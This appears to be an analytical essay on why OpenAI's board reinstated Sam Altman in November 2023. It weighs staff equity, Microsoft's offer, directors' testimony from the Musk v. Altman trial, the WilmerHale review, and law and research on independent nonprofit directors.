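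Brockman does not fit this pattern, because he resigned on Friday despite his large stake. Unless nearly all his units had vested, he most likely resigned because he was angry or unwilling to stay without Altman, and did not base the decision on money.

Concern for the mission is harder to separate from money, because it can produce the same coordination game. E could stand for anything an employee valued at OpenAI that would disappear if colleagues left, such as a strong research team or a chance to make AI safer. Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher who signed to keep the staff out of Microsoft, had reason to care what her colleagues would do even if she had owned no units. Some employees who cared only about the mission could instead have been willing to follow their colleagues to Microsoft because, as quailia pointed out, they might have expected to achieve more there than in the "empty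 shell" of OpenAI.

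## Why the directors gave way: their testimony

The November letter had no legal force. When it came out, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four board seats, and none of them owned equity that a collapse could have wiped out. They could have let the staff leave, kept Emmett Shear as chief executive and stayed on the board. Several of the people involved later explained under oath, in depositions and at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, why the board reversed itself.

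### What Microsoft's offer changed for the board

Toner gave the most direct explanation. She testified that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to Luciano-Adams. The offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

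The offer also changed what would happen if the staff carried out their threat. After the firing, executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said Toner replied that it would be consistent, and put it even more directly than that. Her remark, which the signers of the letter held against the board, is easier to understand if she expected the staff to scatter. A director who thought OpenAI was becoming dangerous under Altman might have preferred its researchers to spread out among many employers, where they would need years to rebuild what they had.

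Microsoft's offer made that outcome unlikely, because most of the staff would have kept working together there. The safety researcher Rosie Campbell feared this when she signed the letter. The directors would have lost OpenAI without slowing the work or making it safer. If they took Altman back, the nonprofit would at least keep its legal control, and they could bargain over who would exercise it. Toner does not spell out this reasoning in the quoted testimony, but it is the most natural reading of her phrase about the mission.

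Toner had some reason to stress Microsoft's part, since losing to one of the world's largest companies is less embarrassing than losing to one's own staff. But messages from that weekend partly support her. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 texts that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration", so at least one director was apparently looking for a settlement before the letter became public. Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that his proposal did not work and that they needed to prepare "plan b", presumably the move to Microsoft.

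In the same exchange, Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, so he knew about it before the directors received it. The employees may still have signed it sincerely, but the letter was part of his negotiation as well as a protest by his staff.

Murati answered that the letter "wouldn't matter". The directors "don't care if everyone quits", she wrote, and just did not want Altman's "hand on agi". They may have hidden their concern from her, because they knew by then that she was trying to rehire him. Still, her description fits Toner's remark to the executives and suggests that the threat of mass resignations alone was not enough to change the board's mind.

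Early on Monday Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, that they were "close to having the board resign", because Sutskever had signed, but the three outside directors held out until late on Tuesday.

### Sutskever's two votes

Sutskever had done more than most to bring about the firing. He wrote a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the outside directors, and said in his deposition that he had thought termination was appropriate. On 16 November, the day before the announcement, he, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the document that dismissed Altman. Five days later he voted with the board to reinstate him, according to Piedmont Exedra. He told the jury that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

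He gave the same reason in the deposition: "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed" (Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). At the trial he added that he had put his life into the company and "simply cared for it" (WIRED, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*).

He also had far more money at stake than the other three directors who voted. Heath suggests that the roughly $4 billion in vested units implied by Lightcap's estimate made him OpenAI's largest individual shareholder at the time. That was a little under 5 percent of the company at the $86 billion valuation that Lightcap almost certainly used. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever’s OpenAI equity could be worth $100 billion, court records reveal* uses a valuation of $29 billion instead, which would have given him 14 percent. By May 2026 his $7 billion stake was only 0.8 percent of the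 company. New investors had diluted everyone's holdings, but he had probably also sold a good deal of his equity.

Money alone cannot explain his first vote. If the valuation had fallen back to $29 billion, his units would have lost more than $2.6 billion in value. He could have avoided that risk by doing nothing, because the outside directors needed him for a majority. Even if he expected OpenAI to carry on as before under a new leader, he had no obvious way to profit from the firing.

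Sutskever's reversal is harder to interpret, because it protected both the company he cared about and his own fortune. He may have had more to fear from a mass departure than his colleagues. One of Lightcap's two figures left out Sutskever's units, so Microsoft might have compensated everyone except him. He had probably signed the letter before Lightcap sent those figures, but he could have guessed that a company run by Altman's allies would not treat him generously.

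A lawyer for Musk asked Sutskever in the deposition whether, on the Saturday after the firing, he had been worried about losing his equity. He said he had not. His own lawyer then instructed him not to reveal what he thought it had been worth. Few people would admit to this worry, so the denial is weak evidence by itself, but his record makes it more believable. He had turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI, according to WIRED, and he had just risked billions to remove its chief executive. Someone who cared that much about who ran OpenAI would also have wanted to save it.

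D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had no equity in OpenAI, but they gave way too. Money could only have influenced their decision indirectly, by affecting what employees, investors and Microsoft did.

### The board's own mistakes

A rival explanation is that the directors lost because they handled the firing badly, and Sutskever partly agrees. In his deposition he called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters", and at the trial he criticised them for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good".

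Toner's testimony supports much of the factual case against the board. According to Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, the directors had not let Altman or Brockman tell their side of the story or pulled their personnel files. They also had not asked Microsoft, other investors or customers for their views. Altman testified that when the directors told him he was fired, he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos and called this "a terrible way to execute it". They replied that it was too late to stop, Lopatto (2026) reported. Altman had an obvious interest in delay, but he was right that the announcement would cause chaos.

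The directors did have specific complaints. In her deposition, which Heath quotes, McCauley agreed that six matters had contributed to the decision or added to the board's concerns:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He claimed that OpenAI's safety board had approved three enhancements to its GPT-4 model.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without a review by the joint safety board.
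- He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He claimed that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, did not need a safety review.

Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings. Some of the evidence was also second-hand. Sutskever conceded that he had relied on Murati for the GPT-4 Turbo story and had not spoken to the lawyer involved. But if the staff had seen a list like this on the Friday, they would have had two accounts to compare. Instead they had the board's unexplained phrase about candour, Lightcap's reassuring memo and whatever Altman's side told them. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there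 had been an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

The directors had a reasonable case for secrecy before the firing. Sutskever sent his memo only to the three outsiders, as a disappearing email, because he believed that if Altman learned of their discussions he "would just find a way to make them disappear". They had some grounds for this fear. In April 2023 Altman had suggested that D'Angelo leave the board because of a conflict of interest. Toner thought the conflict fell short of the standard the directors had agreed on, and that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove someone who had begun to supervise them more actively. With the board split three to three, the outsiders could not risk losing a seat or giving Sutskever time to waver.

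McCauley answers the complaint that the directors never gave Altman a hearing by saying that they "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". That explains why they expected little from a hearing, but even a short one might have corrected errors in the second-hand evidence and would have made the decision easier to defend.

Secrecy could also justify keeping the plan from Microsoft, since Nadella might have told Altman or asked the board to wait. But it hurt the board badly. Jones (2023) reports in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* that by the Monday Nadella was saying "surprises are bad" and promising changes in how OpenAI was governed. He told the jury that he never got a clear explanation of the lack of candour, and he suspected jealousy or miscommunication. He might have backed Altman even after hearing the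 directors' reasons, but without them he had little cause to hesitate.

None of this excuses the board's silence after the announcement, when the firing was no longer secret. The directors may have stayed silent because a detailed explanation would have exposed Murati, the source of most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. They had made her interim chief executive without securing her support. In Toner's account, Murati was "strikingly unsupportive". Toner testified that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". Murati also had no interest, according to Toner, in telling her team how far her own complaints had led to the firing.

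Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She stood by her criticisms of Altman but described them as "completely management related". Toner recalled that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. By Monday, Murati had been the first to sign the letter.

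Murati and the directors were therefore each waiting for the other to justify the firing to the staff. Murati could have said more, but the directors chose the timing and should have checked beforehand whether she would defend the decision publicly. Once she turned against them, they had to look for a chief executive during a crisis. They even discussed merging with Anthropic and giving the job to its head, Dario Amodei, which Toner called "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

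### How much depended on staff equity

If OpenAI had paid its staff only salaries and the week had otherwise gone the same way, investors and Microsoft would still have wanted Altman back, and Microsoft could have hired the whole workforce without spending $25 billion to replace their equity. Fewer employees might have signed the letter, but those who did would have found it easier to leave, so Toner's calculation would have looked much the same, or worse.

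The board would probably have had to take Altman back in some role even if the staff had owned no equity. Losing far fewer than 97 percent of them would still have put the directors in serious trouble. If 200 people, including most of the senior researchers, had been ready to follow Altman, OpenAI would have struggled to develop its next models. The senior executives were also pressing for a new board before the letter appeared, and D'Angelo was already looking for a compromise.

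Equity could still have affected the speed and terms of the settlement. The near-unanimous letter left the directors without visible allies inside the company. If half the staff had been undecided, Shear might have kept OpenAI running for a few weeks while the directors explained themselves or negotiated a better deal. But any estimate of how many people signed because of the money is a guess, and the executives with the largest holdings also had other reasons to organise the campaign.

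If the directors had prepared properly, with reasons they could publish and a successor who supported them, the same equity would have given many employees a reason to accept the new chief executive and return to work. That weekend, employees instead had a financial reason to back Altman, because he had come to look like the only person who could prevent a collapse. The board's mistakes did a lot to put him in that position.

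For this reason, the directors' conduct probably contributed more to the reversal than the staff's equity did. But the equity made the directors' mistakes more damaging, because it gave nearly everyone at the company a personal reason to want the crisis over quickly. Even a well-prepared board would have faced Brockman's resignation, angry investors and Microsoft's desire to keep Altman close, and it might still have lost.

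### The settlement

The directors still had one strong bargaining position, because the nonprofit had no shareholders and only they could lawfully rehire Altman or appoint a new board. If they refused, Altman's side would have had to go to court or move to Microsoft, which Nadella did not really want. This helps explain why a board that had lost nearly all its support could still insist on an investigation, keep D'Angelo in his seat and keep Altman and Brockman off the board for the time being.

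Altman later said on a podcast that the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure of its own. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, played the clip to the jury. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him again, Altman clarified that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Both statements are accurate. The directors won concessions through their legal power but could not use it to keep Altman out.

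Altman also had conditions. Molo pressed him on having required that the old board be removed and that a new one be vetted with Nadella's approval. On the night of the deal, Altman wrote that he was looking forward to returning "with the new board and w satya's support", and Microsoft added the message to Nadella's statement.

A text thread among Altman, Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith shows Microsoft's influence on the choice of directors. According to WIRED, Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors, at least two of whom they vetoed. Scott responded to the suggestion of Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no", GeekWire reported. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a video game executive who had sat on Amazon's board, because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI.

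Nadella called these views suggestions. He testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for them and that the board could have ignored them. The board was legally free to do so, but it could hardly treat Microsoft's objections like anyone else's, because OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers and the directors were trying to avert a mass move to Microsoft. One person Nadella suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, later joined the board.

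Bret Taylor, who became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the board. Before the firing, the old board had considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people from commercial startups. Nadella told the jury that he too had suggested "mostly general business leaders", because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Campbell testified that the replacements lacked the safety experience of the directors who had left.

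McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed him for the board before the crisis. She recalled, with some hesitation, that Taylor had told D'Angelo how long he had known Altman and how many connections they shared. A rule against directors holding equity does not address such a relationship. In 2026 Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". Altman may have been more open with the new board than with the old one, or McCauley may have been right to doubt Taylor's impartiality.

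### The WilmerHale review

Altman returned to OpenAI facing an investigation into his conduct, as Meyer (2023) noted the next morning in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. The investigation was the main concession the departing directors got on the issue that had led them to fire him. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024.

According to that summary, WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They attributed the firing to a loss of trust between Altman and the board. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion and had not expected the firing to destabilise the company. They also found that the directors had moved quickly and had not warned important partners, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. These criticisms closely match Toner's description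 of the process.

The lawyers concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board can be entitled to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, so the directors may still have had good reasons. The summary also rules out concerns about product safety as the cause of the firing, although four of McCauley's six matters involved safety reviews or safety expertise. The two accounts are consistent only if the directors objected to what Altman told them about safety checks and did not think the products were dangerous.

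OpenAI did not publish a written report of the investigation. Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist in May 2024 that the company had given few specifics to justify the conclusion and had not shown a report to employees, the press or the public. Companies often keep legal investigations confidential to protect themselves in later lawsuits, but without a report outsiders could not check how the lawyers had weighed the evidence. The staff had complained in their letter that the old board never gave them written evidence for its allegations. Much of that evidence became public only in 2026, through Musk's lawsuit.

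## What rules on directors' financial interests can do: law and research

Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner had no equity in OpenAI, yet they agreed to bring Altman back. Whether their decision counts against barring directors from having financial stakes depends on the purpose of such rules. The rules come mostly from nonprofit law, and the people who wrote it worried about directors enriching themselves and gave little thought to a workforce that might leave.

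### What the rules are meant to prevent

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out the standard economic account of nonprofits in 1980. Under what he called the nondistribution constraint, a nonprofit can earn a surplus but can't distribute it to the people who control it, beyond reasonable pay for their work. He thought this mattered most where customers or donors can't judge what they are getting. Someone who pays for famine relief abroad, for example, can't easily check that the food arrived. The owner of a relief company could deliver less and keep the difference, but a nonprofit's managers would gain less by doing so.

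*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, disputes that barring managers from taking profits makes nonprofits more trustworthy. Those managers can still benefit from poor work, because it takes less effort. Nobody accused Altman of working too little, but the objection also applies to other things that managers want and can still pursue under the ban, such as growth, prestige or influence.

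The rule against nonprofits distributing a surplus had little effect at OpenAI, because its for-profit subsidiaries could pay investors and staff up to their caps. The nonprofit's employees moved to a subsidiary and received equity there. According to Luciano-Adams, the nonprofit had no full-time employees until recently.

Directors also have a duty of loyalty, which they owe to the shareholders in an ordinary company and to the charity's purposes in a nonprofit. A director with a financial interest in a decision does not automatically breach this duty. Aprill and colleagues cite a Delaware ruling under which a court asks whether the interest was material enough to have "infected the board's decision".

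Even Ilya Sutskever's roughly $4 billion in units probably did not decide either vote, since he first voted against his financial interest and then changed his position along with three directors who had no stakes.

The law also protects directors who have no conflict of interest. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that such directors make with care. This helps explain why the investors who considered suing had trouble finding a claim. They could have argued that the directors took too little care, because the board never heard Altman's side, but they would have struggled to show that D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner stood to gain from the firing.

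California has a stricter rule for charities incorporated there, which the state calls nonprofit public benefit corporations. These are different from the for-profit public benefit corporation OpenAI created in 2025. *Corporations Code section 5227*, published by Public.Law, allows at most 49 percent of a charity's directors to be "interested persons". These are people the charity has paid for services in the past 12 months, not counting reasonable directors' fees, as well as those people's close relatives and in-laws. A court can enforce the limit by ordering the election of more directors or by removing some.

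Under this limit, a board of six could have at most two interested directors. Three of OpenAI's six directors were employees, so the board would have broken the rule if pay from a subsidiary counted as pay from the charity, which the wording leaves open. But OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Aprill and colleagues explain that Delaware alone governs the composition of its board. California's attorney general may still have had authority over charitable assets in the state.

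If the limit had applied, the board would have needed at least four outsiders, enough to remove Altman without Sutskever's vote. The outsiders might have acted earlier or prepared better because they would not have had to worry about Sutskever changing his mind, but the staff would have been just as free to leave.

The limit also does not cover equity. A director with no salary but $1 billion in a subsidiary's stock could count as disinterested, while one who earned $5,000 for occasional advice would not. OpenAI's rule handled this problem better because it restricted financial stakes.

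### How far "no equity" means "no interest"

Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he confirmed in court in May 2026 that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he was running when he co-founded OpenAI. He has repeatedly said that he has no *direct* stake, which is a narrower claim than the one he made to the senators.

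The size of this interest is not public. Even a small one could be worth a lot. Someone who owned 1 percent of a fund that owned 1 percent of OpenAI would have had $8.6 million at the $86 billion valuation. That would still have been tiny compared with the holdings of Brockman and Sutskever, and such an interest is unlikely to have guided how Altman ran the company.

Altman's indirect interest matters more for whether OpenAI complied with its own rule, which allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes. Brockman and Sutskever very likely held equity in November 2023. If Altman already had his indirect interest by then, which seems probable given how long he had been involved with Y Combinator, three of the six directors had a stake, which is not a minority. The board may therefore have broken the rule without the outside directors knowing, unless the rule covered only direct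 holdings.

In May 2024 Toner said on a podcast that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI startup fund, which invests in other companies, while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Altman had given up control of the fund the month before. OpenAI replied that it was disappointed to see Toner return to these issues and pointed to the WilmerHale review, but the reply Meyer quotes does not mention the fund.

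Someone can own a fund on paper without having a right to its profits, and Toner's complaint does not establish that Altman had such a right. But a fund's owner may control which startups get money, and some of those startups may be OpenAI's customers or competitors. Any rule about directors' financial interests depends on directors disclosing them, and the outside directors could not judge whether Altman had a conflict if they did not know he owned the fund.

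Some of Altman's testimony suggests that greed was not his only motive. He told the jury that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and later gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he owned. These gifts may also have won him lasting loyalty among long-serving staff, an advantage that would not appear in a register of directors' interests.

Relationships and outside businesses can influence directors who own no equity. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, had his own AI startup, Sierra, and promised in 2024 to withdraw from decisions where the two companies' interests might overlap. Friendships are harder to regulate. In a 2003 review of British boards, Derek Higgs reported that almost half of the non-executive directors surveyed had got their posts through personal contacts. McCauley's doubts about Taylor concerned this kind of personal tie to Altman.

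### The expert testimony on nonprofit boards

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk on 7 May 2026 about how nonprofit boards normally behave when they control a for-profit company. He had also spent three years running a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees. The Mendocino Voice reported that he said a board's job is to oversee managers, not to manage, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of its most important responsibilities. He said a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

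Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer to assume, among other things, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission. His opinion supports the directors' right to fire Altman only as far as the assumption is true, and their evidence for it was second-hand.

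Schizer spent much of his testimony on Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the recapitalisation of 2025. He thought the nonprofit had given up a great deal in both without properly assessing what it got in return. Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay every participant up to its cap. Luciano-Adams reports these figures from Schizer's testimony and Microsoft's records.

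| | Value placed on contribution | Maximum payout | Payout as a multiple of contribution | Share of the $275 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit | $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 | 2.2 percent |
| Microsoft | $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7 | 33 percent |

Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times as important as the nonprofit's. The multiples in the table favour the nonprofit, so the dispute is mainly about the $60.8 million valuation of the nonprofit's intellectual property. That looks low for the research behind one of the world's most valuable startups, though much of the startup's value came from computing power that Microsoft paid for.

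The 2.2 percent figure also leaves out the nonprofit's claim on everything above the $275 billion. This remainder was supposed to be its main reward, but the caps for investors were due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate a cap would double in just under four years, so the nonprofit might have had to wait much longer for its share.

On cross-examination, Randall Jackson, one of OpenAI's lawyers, challenged Schizer's expertise. Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not put a value on OpenAI's intellectual property. He replied that he didn't need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit board should do. He also said he charged $1,500 an hour, had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 on the case so far and had never been an expert witness before.

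Jackson's main point was that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept it from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more if the board had done its job.

The $200 billion does not refute Schizer, because a charity can be extremely rich and still have made a bad bargain. But without a value for the intellectual property, he could not show how much more the nonprofit should have received. His criticism of the process is stronger than his suggestion that the price was too low. The verdict did not settle the matter, because it was decided on timing.

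Another witness, New York University law professor Hemel, testified that it was "very much the norm" for large nonprofits to have for-profit affiliates, according to AIChief's *NYU Law Prof David Hemel Takes Expert Witness Stand*. He gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, whose affiliate makes the Firefox web browser. His testimony answers the complaint that a charity should not own a large business, but it does not address Schizer's complaint about how the charity and the business divided the money.

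To address worries about conflicts of interest, OpenAI required contracts with the nonprofit to be on terms "at arm's length or more favorable" to it. But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Example Is Lesson for Nonprofit Tandem Entity Formation* notes that the for-profit business had no board of its own, which left the nonprofit's directors responsible for both organisations. Arm's-length terms are hard to ensure when the same people oversee both parties.

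Rules on directors' stakes are most useful for decisions like these, because a director who owned units would gain if the nonprofit took a smaller share. But D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, who had nothing to gain from Microsoft's January 2023 investment, were already on the board when it was made. If Schizer was right about that deal, they still failed to examine it properly.

### The people the rules leave out

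McCauley testified that she had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI when she joined its board in 2018, because its structure was designed "to resist pressure from investors". The structure did protect the directors from being outvoted by investors in November 2023, but most of the pressure came from people who could apply it without having a vote.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, gives the fullest account of this gap. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a public company and make it more profitable by letting it pollute. Each small shareholder may dislike pollution but knows one sale will not decide the outcome, so accepts the higher price. Managers who want to keep control expect this and start polluting before a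 bidder can take over.

Hart and Zingales suggest taking power away from shareholders, which is roughly what OpenAI did. But the company still needed researchers and computing power, and it paid for them partly with claims on future profits. The Harvard chapter calls employees and suppliers with such claims "superstakeholders". They want profits, as shareholders do, and can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or services. Altman told an interviewer in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

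The chapter overstates some of the sums involved. It gives the rise in valuation from $29 billion to $80 billion as nearly 300 percent, when it was about 176 percent. It also puts Microsoft's possible return at 100 times its investment, or $1.3 trillion, but the original limit given at trial was $92 billion. These errors do not affect the main argument, since the staff and Microsoft both had a lot to gain.

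A more serious problem is that the idea of a superstakeholder combines a motive with a source of power. The equity gave employees a reason to want Altman back, but their power over the board came from their skills, which researchers paid only a salary would also have had. According to the chapter, equity makes employees favour riskier, more profitable choices, while staff paid only a salary prefer stability. In November, however, the staff were trying to prevent a collapse, and employees without equity would have wanted to prevent it too.

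None of the legal rules described so far would have restrained either group. Employees are generally free to resign, and Microsoft was free to offer them jobs. Even directors who refuse to sell their votes cannot order a charity's researchers to keep working.

### Research on independent directors

Most research on independent directors concerns ordinary companies. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (1998) was the first large study to follow American companies over a long period. Bhagat and Black measured independence as the fraction of independent directors minus the fraction of insiders, so a board of only insiders scores −1 and a board of only independent directors scores 1. They compared these scores with several measures of long-term performance.

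Companies with more independent boards did not do better. This could be partly because struggling companies appoint more outsiders, which would make independence look worse than it is. Bhagat and Black did find that companies with low profits made their boards more independent, but found no evidence that this helped. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, had 11 independent directors on a board of 14.

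The table applies their measure to OpenAI, counting every outsider as independent. It also shows whether the board would have met California's limit if the limit had applied and had covered pay from subsidiaries.

| OpenAI's board | Outsiders | Employees | Independence score | Within California's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 5 | 3 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Just before the firing | 3 | 3 | 0 | No |
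| After Altman and Brockman lost their seats | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| After the settlement | 3 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

By this measure, OpenAI's board was most independent just after the staff and Microsoft defeated it. Taylor and Larry Summers were not employees, but they got their seats through a negotiation with Altman. The score doesn't distinguish between directors who will stand up to the chief executive and those who merely work elsewhere. This may be one reason studies based on such scores find so little.

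The research also measures success by profits and share prices. OpenAI's directors were supposed to be willing to sacrifice both, so Bhagat and Black's finding is a reason not to expect too much from independence, but it is little evidence about whether independence protects a mission.

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira proposed a reason why tough, independent boards might perform poorly. Directors advise and monitor the chief executive, and they depend on the chief executive for information. A chief executive who shares more information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere, and so may share less with a tough board.

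In a simplified example, a chief executive expects the board's advice to be worth $2 million but would lose $10 million if the board blocked a favourite project. A strict board that knew the details would block the project half the time, an expected loss of $5 million, so the chief executive withholds them. A friendlier board would block it one time in ten, an expected loss of $1 million, so the chief executive shares the details. The friendlier board can supervise the company better because it is better informed.

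OpenAI's outside directors complained of this lack of information. The theory would explain Altman's silence as a reaction to directors who might interfere, but McCauley and Toner saw it as dishonesty. Both could be true, because explaining why he withheld information would not excuse it.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) describes a related model in which shareholders can also get a chief executive to share more information by granting the executive more equity, which reduces the incentive to build an empire at the company's expense. On this view, Altman's lack of equity, which he and OpenAI presented as a safeguard, may have made him harder to supervise. But this remedy suits a nonprofit poorly, because equity would have brought Altman's interests closer to those of OpenAI's investors, and the board's task was to put the mission ahead of those interests.

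Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that directors' knowledge of the business matters. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas (2010) studied American companies that new regulations forced to add outside directors, so the results were not skewed by struggling companies choosing to add them. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and got worse where they could not. An AI laboratory is probably hard for outsiders to learn about, because its work is technical, secretive and fast-moving.

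Foundations that own businesses, which are common in parts of Europe, are a closer comparison with OpenAI. The Harvard chapter reports that these businesses do fairly well financially, and that some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to help preserve the mission. OpenAI had little such separation in 2023, when half the nonprofit's directors were executives of the business. It still has little, because all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* contrasts this with the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, whose board is fully independent.

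### Three ways to read the failure

Critics of OpenAI's structure can argue that independence failed, since the directors had no stakes and their decision was still reversed. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, go further and question the idea of letting self-appointed "mission guardians" overrule investors. They write in the abstract, which LexBlog reproduces, that only one company had tried this before, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, then owned by Unilever. They conclude that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

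The OpenAI directors' experience partly fits this warning. They wanted closer supervision of Altman but ended up with a board that he and Microsoft had helped to choose and that had less expertise in AI safety. But Ben & Jerry's is a single precedent from a very different industry. OpenAI's directors gave way to people who wanted to protect their jobs, their colleagues and their equity. Directors with their own stakes would probably have avoided that conflict only by leaving Altman in place.

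A second group thinks the directors' independence worked as intended. Aprill and colleagues emphasise that most of the directors who removed Altman had no financial interest in the for-profit business. The three scholars argue that these directors were carrying out their legal duties if they acted because of the concerns reported in the press. Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-Profit LLCs* likewise describes a charity's board that took corrective action but did not anticipate the power of employees who threatened to leave.

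On this reading, enforcement failed. Aprill and colleagues list the people who might have protected the charity's purposes afterwards. Delaware's attorney general could have intervened or authorised someone else to sue, but the state is "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits and regulators have small budgets. It was unclear whether former directors could sue. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were later less passive than the scholars feared, and reviewed the 2025 recapitalisation before approving it.

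Legal enforcement would have helped little during the five days, though, because nobody disobeyed the board in a way that a court could have corrected. An attorney general could have stopped OpenAI from giving away the charity's assets, but could not have made 747 people work for Emmett Shear. The board lacked a practical way to keep the company running without Altman.

The third reading is that directors without a stake in the company know too little about it and have no standing with its staff. The Harvard chapter speculates that OpenAI's board was too far from daily work to foresee how employees and Microsoft would react. The WilmerHale review gives this some support, because it found that the directors had not expected the firing to destabilise the company.

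Sutskever is the main difficulty for this explanation. He had a huge stake in the company, worked with the staff every day and was one of its most admired researchers, yet he went ahead with the firing and was apparently as surprised as the others. His standing did not persuade many colleagues to accept it either. A few more directors with equity would probably not have improved the board's judgment. Securing Mira Murati's support beforehand would have helped more, and the directors could have tried that without owning any equity.

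The second reading fits the evidence best if "enforcement" includes the practical means of carrying out a decision. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could vote against Altman without losing money, which made the firing easier. They still needed Sutskever's vote, so their financial independence was not enough to remove Altman. Afterward, their lack of equity did not help them hold the company together.

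### Changing what staff own

If the threat comes from employees with equity, a company could change the terms of that equity. The Harvard chapter considers performance share units, where the number of shares employees receive after about three years depends on the company's performance. An employee might receive 1,200 shares if the company met its safety goals and 600 if there was a serious accident. Someone would have to measure safety, and the chapter argues that an outside body would be better than the board, which might itself drift from the mission. Three years is also too short to account for dangers that may appear decades later.

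Such units would have made little difference in November 2023. They would have been worthless if OpenAI had collapsed, whatever its safety record, so employees would have had the same financial reason to prevent a collapse.

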